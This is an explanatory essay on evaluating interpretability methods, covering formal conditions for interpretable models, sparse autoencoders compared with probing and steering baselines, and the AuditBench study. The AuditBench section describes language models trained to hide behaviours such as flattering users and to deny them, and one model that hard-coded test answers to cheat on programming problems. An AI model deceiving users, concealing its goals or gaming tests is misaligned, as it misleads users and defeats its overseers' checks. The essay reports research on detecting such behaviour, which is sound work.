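Each condition comes with a formula that equals zero when the condition holds. The formula for the second compares the directions in which small changes to the model's state affect the output with those in which they affect the concepts. Suppose the state consists of two numbers, *x* and *y*, the only shared concept is *x*, and the output is *x* + *y*. The output is equally sensitive to both numbers, so half of its squared sensitivity lies outside the concept:

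violation = 1²/(1² + 1²) = 0.5.

If the output were 3*x*, the violation would be 0.

The formula can detect real failures, but its intermediate values are hard to interpret because they depend on the units used. Suppose *y* is a length in centimetres. In millimetres, *y* is ten times as large, so the same output becomes *x* + 0.1*y*, and the violation is 0.1²/(1² + 0.1²), or about 0.01. The score falls to about a fiftieth of its earlier value, though the model hasn't changed. A score of exactly zero means the same thing in any units, but intermediate scores can't be used to rank models unless everyone also agrees on how to scale the state.

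The formula doesn't work for networks of gates. It divides by the number of independent directions in which a small change affects the output, and that number is zero because a gate's output stays the same until an input flips. The condition behind the formula still makes sense, and someone could check it by listing pairs of inputs that agree on every shared concept and testing whether the network treats both inputs in each pair alike.

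Barbiero and colleagues distinguish formal properties from choices that depend on the user. Researchers who accept the same premises can prove or compute how far a model satisfies them without a user study. Deciding which premises to adopt and how to present the model's behaviour does call for studies with users. Two laboratories that disagree about a model could at least find out whether they disagree about the premises or the calculation.

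One experiment tested whether three models that handle both images and text could sort copies of a handwritten digit by how red they were. The models disagreed with one another in most cases and often got the order wrong. Two of them sometimes changed their answer when the same two images swapped places. A team that used these models to label training images for redness would have introduced errors into a supposedly interpretable concept. One model got the order completely right, without further training, when each image was compared with a series of examples already sorted by redness.

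However, even the formal part leaves a good deal to human judgement. Someone has to choose the vocabulary, and testing alignment requires data on how people apply it. The first condition also checks only the order, so if the concept were a handwritten digit's value, a network that always outputs a value one too high would pass.

The third condition leaves the most to judgement, because the user decides which combinations are tractable. If the user accepts weighted sums, the condition does not limit how many concepts they can include. Barbiero and colleagues trained language models with 623 concepts and count them as meeting this condition because the concepts feed into a weighted sum. Yet they found that the predictions of another language model, Steerling-8B, depended mostly on about 500 concepts, and acknowledged that this was too many for a person to inspect easily. It would be reasonable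 to add a limit on the number of concepts, but somebody would have to choose it.

The researchers' treatment of decision trees is also debatable. In their comparison of methods, trees fail all three conditions because nothing in a tree's design guarantees that its inputs match the user's concepts. That is fair for a tree that splits on pixels, but a doctor reading a tree that splits on blood pressure would probably consider the inputs to be concepts already, and so judge the same design differently.

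The Standard Interpretable Model still requires agreement, because different premises about the user yield a different theory. People have to agree on premises instead of a measure, which may be easier because premises can be discussed explicitly. Barbiero and colleagues leave open whether their three conditions cover everything that matters. Their experiments measure properties of language models, and a further study would have to show that people predict a model better when it meets the conditions.

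### Gaming an agreed score

If the field agreed on a score, researchers would optimise it. The Standard Interpretable Model makes this easy, because its formulas serve both as measures and as training objectives. In controlled experiments, Barbiero and colleagues found that a model only trained to satisfy the conditions did so approximately, and only on inputs like those in training. When they built the conditions into the model's design, the conditions held for all inputs. Two models could therefore get similar scores on familiar data and behave very differently on other inputs.

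A team could also improve its score on the second condition by adding concepts. If a model's state has 1,000 numbers and the team defines 1,000 independent concepts, every small change to the state changes at least one of them, so the violation is zero whatever the model computes. The concepts could be correctly labelled trivia, such as the number of commas in a passage, and a long weighted sum of them would still pass the third condition.

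Without a standard, teams can game validation in a different way, by picking the measure on which their method looks best. Readers may never learn which other measures they tried. An agreed score would make that harder, and critics could focus on finding faults in one test. It is probably best to agree on several tests that are hard to pass with the same trick, and to keep some test cases hidden until the model is final. For example, a model padded with trivial concepts would do badly if doctors also had to predict its decisions for new patients.

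### Whether sparse autoencoders beat simple methods

Some researchers avoid the problem of measurement by asking whether an interpretation is useful. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so nobody can check a sparse autoencoder's latents against one. But if the latents do capture those concepts, they should help with some real task on which success is hard to fake.

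They chose probing, with questions such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They collected 113 datasets and trained some probes on latents and others directly on the language model's internal state. For each dataset, they picked the probe that did best on validation data, first from the ordinary methods alone and then with the latent-based probes included. This reproduces the choice a practitioner would face.

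With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked a latent-based probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including such probes slightly lowered average performance on the final test. Latent-based probes also did not improve average performance when examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. When the researchers corrupted some of the training labels or changed the type of text, ordinary probes generally did better.

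How well latents appear to perform depends heavily on the methods they are compared with. Most of the probes used only the last token of each text, and with those probes latents beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets. When the latent-based probes could use every token, they did better on 19.6% of a sample of 60 datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues then gave the ordinary methods a good way to use every token too, and the figure fell to 8.7%. The latents were the same in the last two comparisons, so the drop reflects only the improvement in the ordinary methods.

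Another task is steering, or changing a model's internal state to make it write about a chosen concept. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate from 0 to 2 how well each text included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. They combined the three ratings with a harmonic mean, which gives 1.5 for ratings of 2, 2 and 1, and 0 if any rating is 0. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by further training of the model. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at steering, or at detecting whether a text contained a concept.

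Poor labels may have been part of the problem. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled latents by matching their activity to users' topic tags on online forum posts. They kept the best 50 matches and chose a steering strength for each latent separately. These latents steered the model almost as well as LoRA, a method of further training that takes little compute, though prompting was still better. The comparison with LoRA is not quite even, because LoRA was scored on the original AxBench concepts. The forum tags were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. But on the rating for including the concept, the latents nearly matched prompting on the same tags, which suggests that some of what the latents could do had been missed because of poor labels.

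An autoencoder's interpretability score only weakly predicts how well it steers a model. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders and found a rank correlation of 0.298 between their automatic interpretability scores and their steering scores. In a random pair, the autoencoder with the higher interpretability score steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they concentrated on latents that strongly affected the model's next-token predictions, steering improved and the correlation fell to about zero.

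### Finding hidden flaws

Looking for hidden flaws is closer to what safety researchers want from interpretability. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. A language-model agent examined each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

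The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target model, and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another language model to write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, and didn't use the target's internals. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of target.

The tools did help in particular cases. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. For one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's active latents were related to AI governance and criticism of government. With three other tools, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 runs.

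In another case, the agent failed to follow up on a good clue from the autoencoder. The target model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. Latents for the format of competitive programming problems were active, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A more capable investigator might have solved the case with the same latents, so the low success rate doesn't show that the latents were uninformative.

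### Usefulness and understanding

A method can be useful without helping anyone understand the model. Prompting was the best way to steer, and it requires no knowledge of the model's internals. Petersen and colleagues' gate networks classify images very quickly, whether or not anyone can understand the networks. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from a cycle of about 18 years without knowing what the Moon was or how it moved. If usefulness were the standard of interpretability, all of these would count as successes.

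Understanding something can also be useless for a given task. Astronomers know why eclipses happen but can't prevent them. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own test. Even if latents matched a model's true concepts perfectly, they might improve probes only slightly, because ordinary probes are already good. Failure on a practical task is therefore evidence that a method doesn't help with that task, but much weaker evidence that its explanations are wrong.

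Usefulness is better evidence of understanding when success depends on the explanation being right. In one of the failures in the probing research, a latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing that phrase almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 where guessing would score 0.5. On French translations its score fell to 0.64. The researchers suspected that the latent responded to the English words rather than to living rooms, so they had the phrase translated into 15 languages and measured the latent's activity on each version. It was most active on the English and did not activate on the French. The latent did not produce a better probe, but the corrected explanation passed a test that the original label would have failed.
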